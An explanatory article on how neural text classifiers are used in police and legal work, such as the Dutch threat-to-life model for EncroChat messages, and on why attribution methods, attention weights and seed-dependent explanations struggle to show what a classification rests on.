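# The limits of explaining neural text classifiers in legal and investigative work

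## Text classifiers in investigations and court cases

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category, usually by giving it a score between 0 and 1. Spam filters are the most familiar kind. Police forces use text classifiers to find death threats in seized chats and to sort their own records, and lawyers use them to decide which of a client's documents they must give to the other side. Almost all of the stronger classifiers are now neural networks. Their behaviour comes from millions of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure has adjusted on examples, rather than from rules written by a person.

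A police officer can ask a colleague why a message looked like a threat, but a neural classifier returns a score such as 0.93, and its code contains no reason for that number. Researchers have built many methods to explain such scores afterwards, but the explanations are incomplete and sometimes misleading. How much this matters depends on how the classifier produces the score and what people then do with it.

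### From a message to a score

A classifier for death threats might have to label a message like "He goes to sleep tonight" (an invented example). Most current classifiers of this kind are transformers, the type of neural network used in today's language models. A transformer updates its representation of each word using the other words in the message.

The program first splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of tens of thousands. A common word such as "sleep" is a single token, while a slang term or a misspelling is usually split into several. The program then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds information about the token's position. In the base version of BERT, a widely used model that Google released in 2018, each vector has 768 numbers. At this stage, "sleep" has the same vector in a death threat as in a message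 about a tired child, apart from the information about position.

A stack of layers then changes the vectors; BERT's base version has twelve. Each layer begins with attention, the step that moves information between tokens. The network multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight of token *j* in the update of token *i* is

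a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where *d* is the length of the query vectors and the sum runs over all tokens in the message. The weights for one token are positive and add up to 1. The network takes the values of all tokens in those proportions and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to token *i*'s vector. Several such computations, called heads, run side by side. A small further network then transforms each vector on its own, and the next layer starts from there. After a few layers the vector at "sleep" depends on "he", on "tonight" and on everything else in the message, which is how the classifier can give "He goes to sleep tonight" a different score from "I'm going to sleep".

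The final layer is simple by comparison. It takes one vector *h* that stands for the whole message (often the vector at a special marker in front of the text, sometimes an average over all tokens), computes z = w · h + b with learned *w* and *b*, and squeezes the outcome into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A *z* of 0 gives 0.5, a *z* of 2 gives 0.88, and a *z* of −3 gives about 0.05.

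People still have to choose a threshold, the score above which they treat a message as a threat. Their choice depends partly on how many messages they can read. If a threshold lets through one in a thousand of 25 million messages, officers have 25,000 to open. A lower threshold catches more threats, but also more messages that aren't threats. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a message is a threat only if someone has checked, on labelled messages, that about nine in ten with that score are threats.

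### Fine-tuned and prompted classifiers

One of two common ways to classify messages with a language model is to use a fine-tuned classifier, a pretrained model that its developers train further on labelled examples. They attach a new final layer, run a labelled message through the network to get a score, and compute an error, which is −log(score) if the message is labelled a threat and −log(1 − score) if it is not. Then they shift all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat this many thousands of times. They never give the network a definition of "threat", so it can learn what the labellers meant by the word only from their labels.

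A prompted classifier is a general language model that is given written instructions but no further training. Its layers work in the same way, but they produce a probability for every possible next token, and the word the model outputs is the classification. A developer can recover a score by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", though a tool may keep only the word. *AI and the Law* (2025) describes a typical set-up, in which ChatGPT judged whether short evidence notes described an offence under Polish law. The test set contained 268 handwritten cases of three to five sentences, half of which described offences. *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2024) applies the approach to police incident reports.

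Prompted classifiers are quick to set up because nobody has to label thousands of texts first, and vendors are moving towards prompting too. Forensic Focus' *Agentic AI For Digital Investigations* (2026) introduces Cellebrite's Genesis, a product that lets investigators ask questions about the data from a seized device. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reports that British police are getting tools from the software company Palantir that analyse phone data with AI.

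A defence lawyer could at least read the instruction to a prompted classifier, since it is in plain language. But it records what the operator asked for, and the network may do something else. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) describes using OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify suspicious text messages that British phone users had reported. On the first attempt, the model put almost half of the scam messages in the category "Others", which surprised the researchers. The categories may have fitted the messages badly, or the model may have applied them oddly, and the prompt alone was not enough to determine which.

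### The threat-to-life model

The Dutch police used a classifier with an unusually full public record. EncroChat was an encrypted phone network with about 60,000 users, and organised crime groups used it to arrange drug deals and killings. French investigators placed a software implant on an EncroChat server in Roubaix, and from 1 April 2020 they collected messages live and shared them with the Dutch police. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police used deep learning model to predict threats to life* reports at least 25 million messages, while a Dutch trade report, Security Management's *NFI model filtert doodsbedreigingen uit criminele chats*, gives about 20 million. Both totals are too large for any team to have read every message in time to warn anyone.

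The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), the forensic laboratory of the Dutch justice ministry, had a model ready on the day the messages began to arrive. Its big-data team had started in late 2019 with a network that recognised talk about drugs. It was trained first on web pages and newspaper articles to learn general language, then on messages from suspected criminals to learn how they write. For threats, Computer Weekly reports, the team drew up a list of signal words, including "dead", "sleep", "dolls", "pop off" and "disappear". Police officers labelled sentences containing these words as threatening or non-threatening, because words such as "sleep" also appear in harmless messages. The team used tens of thousands of these sentences for training. Europol helped with similar word lists in French and English, according to Security Management, and results that officers have checked are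 added to the training data.

This is a fine-tuned classifier in the sense above. It is less clear whether it is a transformer, because the public descriptions use only the terms "deep learning" and "language model".

The way the model was trained gives some idea of where it might go wrong. Officers labelled sentences that contained signal words, so threats phrased without those words were unlikely to enter the training set. If officers mostly check messages with high scores, their feedback will correct false alarms far better than misses. These are expectations based on how the data was collected, and no public account documents such a failure.

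Den Bruinen and Coumans (2025), in *Landschap schets*, a collection of AI cases for the Dutch justice ministry, stress that the model ranked new messages almost as they arrived instead of searching a finished archive. A special police team acted on the results. By July 2020, Dutch investigators had warned 22 people that they were in danger. Rijgersberg (2023), in *Threat to Life*, a conference talk by one of the NFI's data scientists, speaks of dozens. The NFI's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2023) credits the work with preventing assaults, kidnappings and killings.

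Den Bruinen and Coumans also write that the analysis would have been impossible in the available time without AI. But investigators at Europol and Britain's National Crime Agency searched EncroChat traffic by keyword, without the Dutch model, and by July 2020 the agency reported that it had prevented 200 threats to life. The figures do not show that keywords did better, because the Dutch figure counts people warned and the British figure counts threats averted. They do leave open how much the Dutch network added to its own list of signal words.

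The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register lists the *Threat To Life model* as in use since April 2020, in an entry last changed on 15 December 2025. According to the entry, the model gives each message a threat score between 0 and 1, and people check the score to avoid false alarms and decide whether to alert someone or intervene. The entry includes a warning that the model "can sometimes have blind spots", so that it misses some threatening messages and raises some false alarms, but gives no rate for either error.

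The "Impact assessment" field reads "Field not filled in," but someone may have made an assessment without reporting it. The *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), the guide to the register from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (the interior ministry), explains that the law does not require organisations to fill in any field, and that the website shows this phrase wherever an important field is left empty. The NFI itself describes the register as unfinished.

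The model's category does not explain the gap either. The model falls under "Other algorithms", below "High-risk AI systems" and "Impactful algorithms", but a search tool for cold-case files in the same bottom category lists a data protection assessment and a quick ethics scan. The low category makes some sense to the extent that the *IAMA* (2026), the Dutch human-rights assessment for algorithms, ties "impactful" to direct legal effects on people. A threat score has no legal effect of its own, though it does influence whose messages an officer opens.

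The Dutch officials Den Bruinen and Coumans call the network partly opaque. They name documentation, explainability tools and legal review as the remedy but do not specify which explainability tools. In its annual report, the NFI (2026) describes its AI in general as scientifically validated and says that the expert using a tool stays in charge and checks its output. The report contains no test results for this model.

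### What an error costs, and who can notice it

The threat-to-life model produces leads, which forensic specialists call triage. *Detection of Hate and Threat in Digital Forensics* (2026) places triage before human review to cope with volume. When the model raises a false alarm, an officer spends a minute reading the message and can usually see the mistake. At worst, somebody who was in no danger receives a warning. A missed threat can lead to a death, and hardly anyone is in a position to notice it, because an officer who checks high scores does not open a message that scored 0.04. The miss is discovered only if the attack happens and somebody goes back through the phone.

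Filtering is a different use, because the classifier determines which texts a person sees at all. Lawyers filter on a large scale when they search a client's files for documents they must disclose. If the tool discards a relevant document, this harms the opposing party, who does not know the document exists. The side that ran the tool could find it by sampling the discarded documents, but has little incentive to look hard. In a criminal case, the person harmed may be a suspect whose exculpatory message nobody read. Hansken (2023), the NFI's platform for seized data, provides a partial remedy in the Netherlands by letting defence lawyers who have permission view EncroChat material from their own computers and look for what the police missed.

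In practice, using a classifier to generate leads can become a way of filtering texts. An officer who works down a ranked list and stops at the end of the shift has filtered out the remaining texts, even if the manual describes the tool only as a source of leads.

A classifier serves as evidence when its output is offered to a court as a reason to believe something. The threat scores do not need to be used as evidence. Dutch courts hearing EncroChat cases quoted the messages themselves, such as "Doe een kogel in zijn hoofd" ("put a bullet in his head"), which a judge can read without knowing how the police found them. With the NFI's voice software, by contrast, the program's output is part of the finding. The Algorithm Register's *Automatic speaker comparison* entry describes the software as one method for finding out whether a suspect and an offender have the same voice. If a court relies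 on a wrong output of this kind, it may convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. The opposing party's experts are best placed to notice the error, provided they get enough access to test the program.

Andreas Antonsen, who founded a Swedish company that sells text-analysis software to police, makes a similar distinction in an interview with Forensic Focus. Antonsen treats exploratory triage and findings that must survive cross-examination as separate products, and says marketing tends to blur them. The company's tool relies on word lists that cite a source for many terms, so an investigator can point to the entry instead of defending a model score. Antonsen is promoting the company's product, and the tool also uses a neural model to confirm matches, but the distinction is sound. Investigators can still treat triage output as a finding without any change to the software. TechSpot's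 *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (October 2026) reported that a Derbyshire officer faces a misconduct inquiry over the alleged use of Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases.

### What "why this result?" can mean

Dutch police use a second text classifier to sort their own records by whether they concern a given form of "undermining", the Dutch label for the corrosive effects of organised crime on society. The Algorithm Register's *Text classification for undermining themes* entry, changed in May 2026, mentions explanations that accompany the results, made with "a technique that shows why something was judged as it was". It does not name the technique, which matters because "why" can mean at least four different things.

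Suppose a classifier gave "He goes to sleep tonight" a threat score of 0.93. An officer might want to know which words mattered. The answer would be an attribution, which gives each token a number meant to measure its contribution to the score, such as a high one for "sleep" and a low one for "goes". A developer might ask which internal features were at work, meaning patterns of activity inside the layers that correspond to something a person can name, such as talk of killing. A defence lawyer may care more about which training examples lie behind the score. If the score can be traced to thirty sentences in which officers had marked "sleep" as a threat, ten of them wrongly, highlighting words in the new message would not reveal this. Someone else may ask what change would have altered the result. That calls for a counterfactual, an altered version of the text. For example, replacing "he"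 with "I" might lower the score to 0.1.

A correct answer to one of these questions can leave the others open. No one can tell from a large number on "sleep" whether the network has connected the word with killing or only with the threat label, because the word was common in the sentences labelled as threats. In the second case the word would be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not a legitimate reason for applying it.

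Answers to all four questions can also convince people without being true. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a human reader. An explanation can have either quality without the other. If the network reacted to a nickname that happened to occur in many labelled threats, an explanation that highlights the nickname is faithful, but it will look like a malfunction to an officer. One that highlights the word "sleep" will look right to the officer even though it is wrong. An officer's approval of an explanation therefore measures only its plausibility.

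According to the threat-to-life entry in the Algorithm Register, the system determines how serious a threat is by looking at signal words and the situation in which they are used. This is close to accurate as a description of how the NFI and the police chose and labelled the training sentences, but the entry cites no test of whether the trained network arrives at its scores that way.

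## Why a network's weights do not show what a classification rests on

Some classifiers do have weights that a person can read. The standard example is logistic regression on word counts, a method much older than today's neural networks. The training procedure fits one coefficient *w* for each word in the vocabulary, and the classifier adds up the coefficients of the words in the message:

z = b + w_1 · n_1 + w_2 · n_2 + ...

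Here *n_j* is the number of times word *j* occurs and *b* is a constant. The classifier turns *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the same formula a neural network uses in its last layer. Suppose that *b* is −2 and that the coefficients are 1.5 for "sleep", 0.8 for "tonight", 0.3 for "he", and 0 for "goes" and "to" (all invented numbers). "He goes to sleep tonight" then gets a *z* of 0.6 and a score of 0.65.

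Every part of this score is visible. The word "sleep" adds 1.5 to *z* in every message that contains it, whatever the other words are, and without it this score would be 0.29. A defence lawyer could sort the coefficients by size and notice a street name near the top. The list doesn't show whether 1.5 is a sensible value for "sleep", but it does show that the classifier uses that value.

The drawback of readable models is lower accuracy. A model that only counts words must give "the dealer shot the witness" and "the witness shot the dealer" the same score. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, measured the accuracy gap between classifiers that had to tell opinion pieces from news reports in the French-language Belgian press. Their logistic regression used nineteen readable features, such as the share of adjectives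 and of first-person pronouns, and classified 88.9% of the test articles correctly. Versions of CamemBERT, a French transformer with 110 million weights, classified 93.1% to 96.6% correctly.

### What a transformer does to the words

The last layer of a transformer is also a logistic regression, and anyone with the model file can print its coefficients. But the coefficients apply to the entries of the vector *h* that the earlier layers produce, and those entries don't stand for words.

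One reason is that attention mixes the words' vectors in every layer, so from the second layer on it mixes vectors that are already mixtures. "He goes to sleep tonight" has seven positions if each word is one token and the network adds a marker at each end. In a network with twelve layers, information from "sleep" can reach the front marker by 7^11 routes, or about two billion. The file of weights also doesn't contain the proportions in which the vectors mix. The network computes them separately for each message, so "sleep" has no fixed coefficient that an expert could look up.

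Each layer ends with a small network of units called neurons. Some neurons respond mainly to one recognisable topic, such as killing or football, but many respond to several unrelated ones, which makes the network harder to interpret. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a pattern of activity across many of them. Researchers call this a distributed representation.

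For example, two neurons can represent three concepts. Let killing be the pattern (1, 0), football (−0.5, 0.87) and cooking (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows at equal angles in a plane. A later step that takes the first neuron's value and sets negative values to zero gets 1 for a message about killing and 0 for a message about football or cooking. The network can therefore detect killing reliably as long as messages rarely combine the topics. But a person who looks only at the first neuron sees it react to all three. In 768 dimensions, only 768 directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but vastly more can be nearly so, which leaves room for a great many overlapping concepts. A later section covers sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating these concepts.

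Even a perfect list of concepts would not show how they combine, and a word like "not" can reverse the effect of what follows it. A readable model could include a coefficient for every pair of words, but a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has about 450 million pairs and 4.5 trillion triples. A transformer handles such combinations without listing them. Bogaert and colleagues point out that maps that shade each word by its importance can't show these combinations either, because a relation between two distant words has no location in the text to shade.

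This is true even for someone who has the complete program. A court order can, at least in principle, make a vendor disclose secret software, but the owner of a neural classifier doesn't know the grounds of a classification either. The code mostly describes matrix multiplications, and a threat detector and a film-review classifier can have identical code but different weights. Access to the weights is still valuable because an expert can then run the classifier on new messages and record its internal activity. But the expert has to experiment to find out what the classifier responds to, as the developers would.

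### Shortcuts

Such experiments have found classifiers that relied on cues no lawyer would accept. One well-documented example comes from legal judgment prediction, the task of predicting a court's decision from a text about the case. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, studied 33,158 individual claims from decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal. Judges write these decisions after they have settled on the outcome, so even their account of the facts can reveal it. Models did better on the texts in which human readers saw such leaks. The researchers then trained a model on only the 4% of features that counted as leakage, and it still outperformed human experts.

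That model would be of little use for real forecasting, because the cues it relies on are in the judgment, which nobody has written yet. Its accuracy alone could therefore mislead someone into thinking it can forecast disputes.

Other legal datasets have similar problems. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) identifies two distracting cues, the length of the facts and which government is accused, neither of which should affect whether the court finds a violation. *Knowledge is Power* (2022) reports that Legal-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, associated an opening square bracket with violations of five articles of law. In another case, the word "the" led it to add a violation of article 5.

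A high score on a test set doesn't rule out a shortcut, because developers usually take the test set from the same source as the training data. Suppose most of the labelled threats for a police classifier came from one gang, whose members share an unusual spelling. If the developers set aside a random tenth of the sentences for testing, the spelling will predict threats as well in that tenth as in the training data. A classifier that has learned only the spelling will pass the test but miss threats from gangs that don't use it.

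Researchers can sometimes see a shortcut operating inside the network. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts whose effect they could control. They found particular attention heads that focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off those heads reduced the effect. This is encouraging for anyone who suspects a specific cue, but the researchers knew in advance which one to look for, and an expert examining a police classifier usually does not.

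### Equally accurate models with different grounds

If test accuracy doesn't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate ground, two models with the same accuracy may work quite differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested this by training BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

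On the standard test, the models were almost indistinguishable, with accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tried sentences in which subject and object swap places. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", though the words are the same. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The worst models apparently treated a sentence as implied whenever its words all appeared in the other one. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the split, which the standard test did not reveal, as one between transformers that used syntax and transformers with a strategy close to the word-count, or bag-of-words, approach.

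McCoy and colleagues had the code and weights of all 100 models, and published the weights. But they found the difference between the models by testing them on a set of specially written sentences.

Researchers call a group of models with nearly equal performance a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and divides developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones. Its example of an arbitrary choice is the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. A developer has no reason to pick seed 7 over seed 8, and can find out what difference the choice makes only by training both models.

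### Explanations from 200 versions of a model

The seed can also change the explanation for a text that every version classifies in the same way. Bogaert and colleagues trained CamemBERT 200 times with different seeds on 8,000 press articles, then picked groups of models whose accuracies didn't differ significantly. They explained each classification with layer-wise relevance propagation (described in the next section), which traces the score back through the network and gives each word a number.

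The correlation between explanations was between 0.12 and 0.18 for one short news text and between 0.34 and 0.47 for another, depending on the group of models. Identical explanations would have a correlation of 1 and unrelated ones a correlation of 0. In a third example, two models appeared to rely on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while another emphasised "parties", "government" and "the European Union". All three correctly classified the text as news. The correlations come from only two texts and differ greatly between them, which is a reason not to generalise from either.

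Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, published in March, looked at what makes explanations vary. For each task they trained 200 models that differed only in the seed, which set the order of the training texts, the initial weights of the final layer and the neurons that training temporarily switched off. They kept models of statistically equal accuracy (100 of them in the first experiment) and used only texts that all of these models classified alike. Their stability measure compares each model's explanation with the average explanation of the others:

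stability = (1/m) Σ_i corr(e_i, mean of all e_j with j ≠ i)

Here *m* is the number of models and *e_i* is the list of numbers that model *i*'s explanation gives to the words of the text. The measure would be around 0 for random explanations and 1 for identical ones. In between, it is higher than the correlation between two individual models' explanations, because averaging removes the peculiarities of single models. If every pair of explanations has correlation *r*, the measure approaches √r when there are many models. A stability of 0.7 then means a correlation of only about 0.5 between any two explanations.

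The researchers kept the first experiment as simple as possible, using 10,000 ten-word sentences in two classes. Every sentence in one class contained the name "John", which was replaced by "James" in the other. All the selected models reached 100% accuracy, the explanations picked out the name, and stability was close to perfect. When the researchers shuffled the words of each sentence before training, stability fell slightly, and the fall was statistically significant for 79 of the 80 texts they compared.

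In the second experiment they kept "John" in the first class but replaced "James" with a random word. The models could still classify every sentence correctly, since any sentence without "John" had to belong to the second class. But this kind of explanation can only assign numbers to words that are present, and what identified the second class was a missing word. Stability for that class fell to around 0.7. The numbers were spread more evenly over the sentence and were somewhat higher at its beginning and end and around the replaced word, though none of these positions had anything to do with the right answer.

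Many categories in legal work are defined by an absence. A document is irrelevant if it contains nothing about the dispute, and a message is harmless if it contains no threat. A lawyer who asks why a tool discarded a document may get a page of highlighted words even though no word on the page was the reason.

The last comparison used real texts. One set of models sorted abstracts of research papers into astrophysics and number theory with 99.8% accuracy, and another sorted the Belgian press articles into news and opinion with about 96% accuracy. Explanations were significantly more stable for the abstracts. Loncour and colleagues suspect that vocabulary explains the difference, because a single technical term can identify an abstract's field, while opinion depends more on how words relate to each other. They also note that the press articles were longer and in French. If they are right about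 vocabulary, the stability of explanations for coded threats such as "he goes to sleep tonight" should be closer to that for the press articles, though nobody has run this experiment on threats.

These results could mean that the models classify on different grounds, or that their grounds are similar but the explanation method represents them poorly. Bogaert and colleagues leave the second possibility open, since one number per word may be too crude to describe what a transformer does. The method has no randomness of its own and produced nearly the same result every time in the John and James test, so it isn't unstable in general. McCoy and colleagues' test with swapped sentences used no explanation method, so it is independent evidence that equally accurate models can differ in substance. Probably both things happen, but the correlations can't show in what proportion.

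Some explanation methods add variation of their own. SHAP, probably the best-known way to score how much each feature contributes to a prediction, usually relies on random sampling. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it repeatedly on the same model and input. In one credit case, the top three factors were loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in the second, although the prediction was the same. Their data were tables of customer and patient records, so the size of the effect for text is unknown.

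### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that part of this instability is unavoidable. Their theorem concerns collinear features, meaning features that tend to rise and fall together, such as a person's salary and bonus. Each model *f* gives every feature *j* an importance φ_j(f), and somebody wants to turn these numbers into a ranking. Caraker and colleagues define three properties that such a ranking might have:

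- It is faithful to a model if it puts *j* above *k* whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could have produced.
- It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of collinear features *j* and *k*, one possible model gives more importance to *j* and another gives more to *k*. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, say *j*. To be stable, it must then put *j* first for every model, including the one that gives more importance to *k*. A faithful ranking would put *k* first for that model, so a complete and stable ranking cannot be faithful. The researchers also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

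The argument depends mostly on the premise that two such models exist, which is supported by symmetry. If *j* and *k* carry the same information, one can take a model that relies on *j* and swap the roles of the two features to get an equally accurate model that relies on *k*. A training procedure with no built-in preference between them will produce each kind of model half the time, so which feature ranks higher in any one model is a matter of chance.

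Correlation between two features is not enough to make their ranking unstable. In one breast cancer dataset, models disagreed in 48% of comparisons about the ranking of two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98. For another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, they disagreed in only 2%, because one feature was clearly more useful than the other. Caraker and colleagues found correlated features but no unstable pairs in a real loan dataset. The words of a message are rarely strictly interchangeable, but a threat that contains both "sleep" and "disappear" may give the network two sufficient cues, and training could lead it to rely on either.

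The measurements come largely from tabular data and models built from decision trees. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair of features whose order of importance flipped in more than 10% of the models. The evidence on text is more limited. Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, with five seeds to recognise positive and negative film reviews, and compared how much attention neighbouring words received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of the pairs, including "not" and "bad". With five models, one differing result is enough to count a pair as unstable, and attention is not the same as the importance scores they used elsewhere. They call this result preliminary and don't claim that it extends the theorem to transformers.

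### The model that was actually used

Caraker and colleagues themselves raise a good objection to this argument. A deployed classifier has one fixed set of weights. If it flagged a message because of the word "sleep", that explanation is correct even if 199 other models would have flagged it because of "tonight". Similarly, two detectives can reach the same conclusion from different clues, and one account does not make the other false.

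The reply works for one classification by one version of a tool, if the explanation is faithful to that version. It is less reassuring once the tool changes. The Dutch threat-to-life model, for instance, gets new training data from results that officers have checked. An expert who examines a case two years later needs the exact weights that produced the score, because a retrained model may give the same score for different reasons. General statements, such as the one in a public register that a model looks at signal words, must also be checked again after each retraining.

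Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importance scores of 25 or more models and reporting a tie where features are interchangeable. The resulting ranking is stable, but it describes what models of this kind tend to use. A defendant who wants to know why the police tool picked out a particular message is asking about a single model, and the average can be wrong about that model.

Bogaert and colleagues argue that this variation creates a legal problem. If an automated judgment came with many explanations, all different to a human reader but equally good by the algorithm's criteria, it would in their view conflict with the requirement that a judgment be comprehensible. Giving the person only one explanation would be partly arbitrary. They would be less troubled if the explanations fell into a few groups that matched recognised readings of the law. Their argument is strongest where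 the explanation is supposed to justify the decision. It is weaker for a police lead, where the justification for acting is the message that an officer has read.

This problem could affect loan applicants, because American lenders must tell the people they reject the main reasons. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with several related kinds of income and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on the model. An applicant might try to earn a larger bonus because of the reason they were given, when another version of the same system would have given salary as the main reason.

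The case for calling a system arbitrary is stronger when the seed changes the outcome itself. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes how models with similar overall error can disagree about individual cases, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. In the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, pairs of models disagreed on an average of 6.9% of the test examples, although their accuracies were never more than 1.2 percentage points apart. If a police classifier behaved this way, whether an officer opened a given message could depend on a seed that a developer chose arbitrarily.

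Ganesh and colleagues caution that such variation isn't always harmful. If every employer used the same model, they would all reject the same applicants, and some deliberate randomness could give those applicants a chance. That argument applies better to markets with many decision-makers than to a criminal investigation, which usually involves one police force and one tool.

An operator can check how much a fine-tuned classifier's results depend on the seed. Bogaert and colleagues needed about four minutes for each pass through their training data and made two passes per model, so training 200 models would take roughly 27 hours on a single graphics processor. The operator could then see whether a disputed message crosses the threshold in nearly all the models or in only half. A police force that uses a prompted classifier can't do the same, because it would need the company behind the language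 model to retrain the whole model.

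## Methods that score each word's contribution

An expert who has the exact version of a classifier that scored a disputed message can try to explain that score, usually with an attribution method, which estimates how much each word contributed. In *Explainable NLLP*, Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues surveyed 40 papers that explain language models for legal texts. Most of the explanations came from attention weights, gradients or LIME, a program that fits a simple model to the classifier's scores on altered copies of a single text. The papers rarely used these explanations to find out where the models go wrong.

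The choice of method depends partly on access to the network. Attention weights, gradients and relevance propagation require its internal numbers. Word deletion, LIME and SHAP require only submitting texts and reading the scores, so an outside expert can use them on a tool whose vendor keeps the network secret. These three methods work badly on a prompted classifier that returns only "yes" or "no", because most small changes to a text don't change the answer.

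### Attention weights

The network already computes attention weights when it classifies a text, so displaying them takes little extra computation. In a classifier that computes its score from a marker token placed before the text, people usually take the last layer's attention weights from that marker to each token and average them over the heads. They then shade each word according to its average weight, a positive number such as 0.4 for "sleep" or 0.02 for "to".

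Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a classifier's output. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains the output, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the output. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the ranking of words by attention had a correlation of about 0.34 with the ranking by how much removing each word changed the output. In one negative review, the network gave "waste" a high attention weight, but the output score stayed at 0.01 when the researchers used different weights that favoured "was".

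Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first finding but disputed the second. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, one text at a time, and left the rest of the network unchanged. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens and the output is one number, so it would be surprising if no other set of weights gave the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a real rival explanation needs a whole model that has learned to work with different attention. They trained such models and got alternatives that were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then gave the weights to a simple classifier that sees each word without its context. On the film reviews, it reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.905 with the original attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival's weights.

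So the original weights did carry information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention provides an explanation but should not be expected to provide the only one. They also found tasks where attention explains very little. On a set of news articles, a network forced to weight every word equally did almost as well as one that had learned its weights (0.960 against 0.964).

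In transformers, attention is even weaker evidence of a word's importance. The layers mix the words' vectors, so a large weight on the position of "sleep" in the last layer may not be a large weight on that word. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through all the layers to correct for this, but it leaves out the value vectors, and a token with a large attention weight and a tiny value vector adds little. Attention weights also don't show whether a word pushes the score up or down. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) show a sentence in which every method they tried gave "questionable" a large number, but only LIME and one gradient method marked it as pushing the score down. Two attention-based rankings put "popular" first. From the formulas for a one-layer attention classifier, Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME capture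 more than attention does.

The dispute is less heated now, but *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the matter contested. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) report that most researchers now use attention to suggest a hypothesis, then change something in the network to test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) applies a similar method to law. Its model predicts which statutes apply to a case and shows the sentences with the most attention. The researchers then remove those sentences to see whether the prediction changes. The evidence comes from this test, and attention only saves time in choosing which sentences to remove.

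In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to turn BERT's attention into word scores that match the words human readers had marked. On hate speech, it matched them better than thirteen existing methods did (an F1 score of 0.473, against 0.396 for the best of the others). Mihaila considers agreement with people the more principled standard where the stakes are high. It seems the less principled one for a contested classification, because a network trained to mark the words a person would mark will tend to mark them even when the classifier relied on something else, making the explanation plausible but not faithful.

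### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method that tests anything is to delete a word, run the classifier again and note how far the score falls. Researchers call it leave-one-out. For a message of 20 tokens it takes 21 runs, and its output is a list of differences:

d_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Here *x* is the message and *f(x)* is its score. Suppose a message contains "sleep" and "tonight", and its other words don't affect the score. The classifier gives it 0.05 with neither word, 0.20 with only "sleep", 0.10 with only "tonight", and 0.85 with both. Deleting "sleep" lowers the score by 0.75, from 0.85 to 0.10, and deleting "tonight" lowers it by 0.65, from 0.85 to 0.20.

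Both numbers are correct, but "sleep" doesn't bring 0.75 to a message by itself. Alone it adds 0.15 and "tonight" alone adds 0.05. The remaining 0.60 of the rise from 0.05 to 0.85 appears only when both are there:

0.85 − 0.20 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.60

An attentive reader might notice that the two drops add up to 1.40, more than the whole score, and suspect that the words work together. Coloured highlighting hides this total, and in a message with six highlighted words, the total would not show which of them work together.

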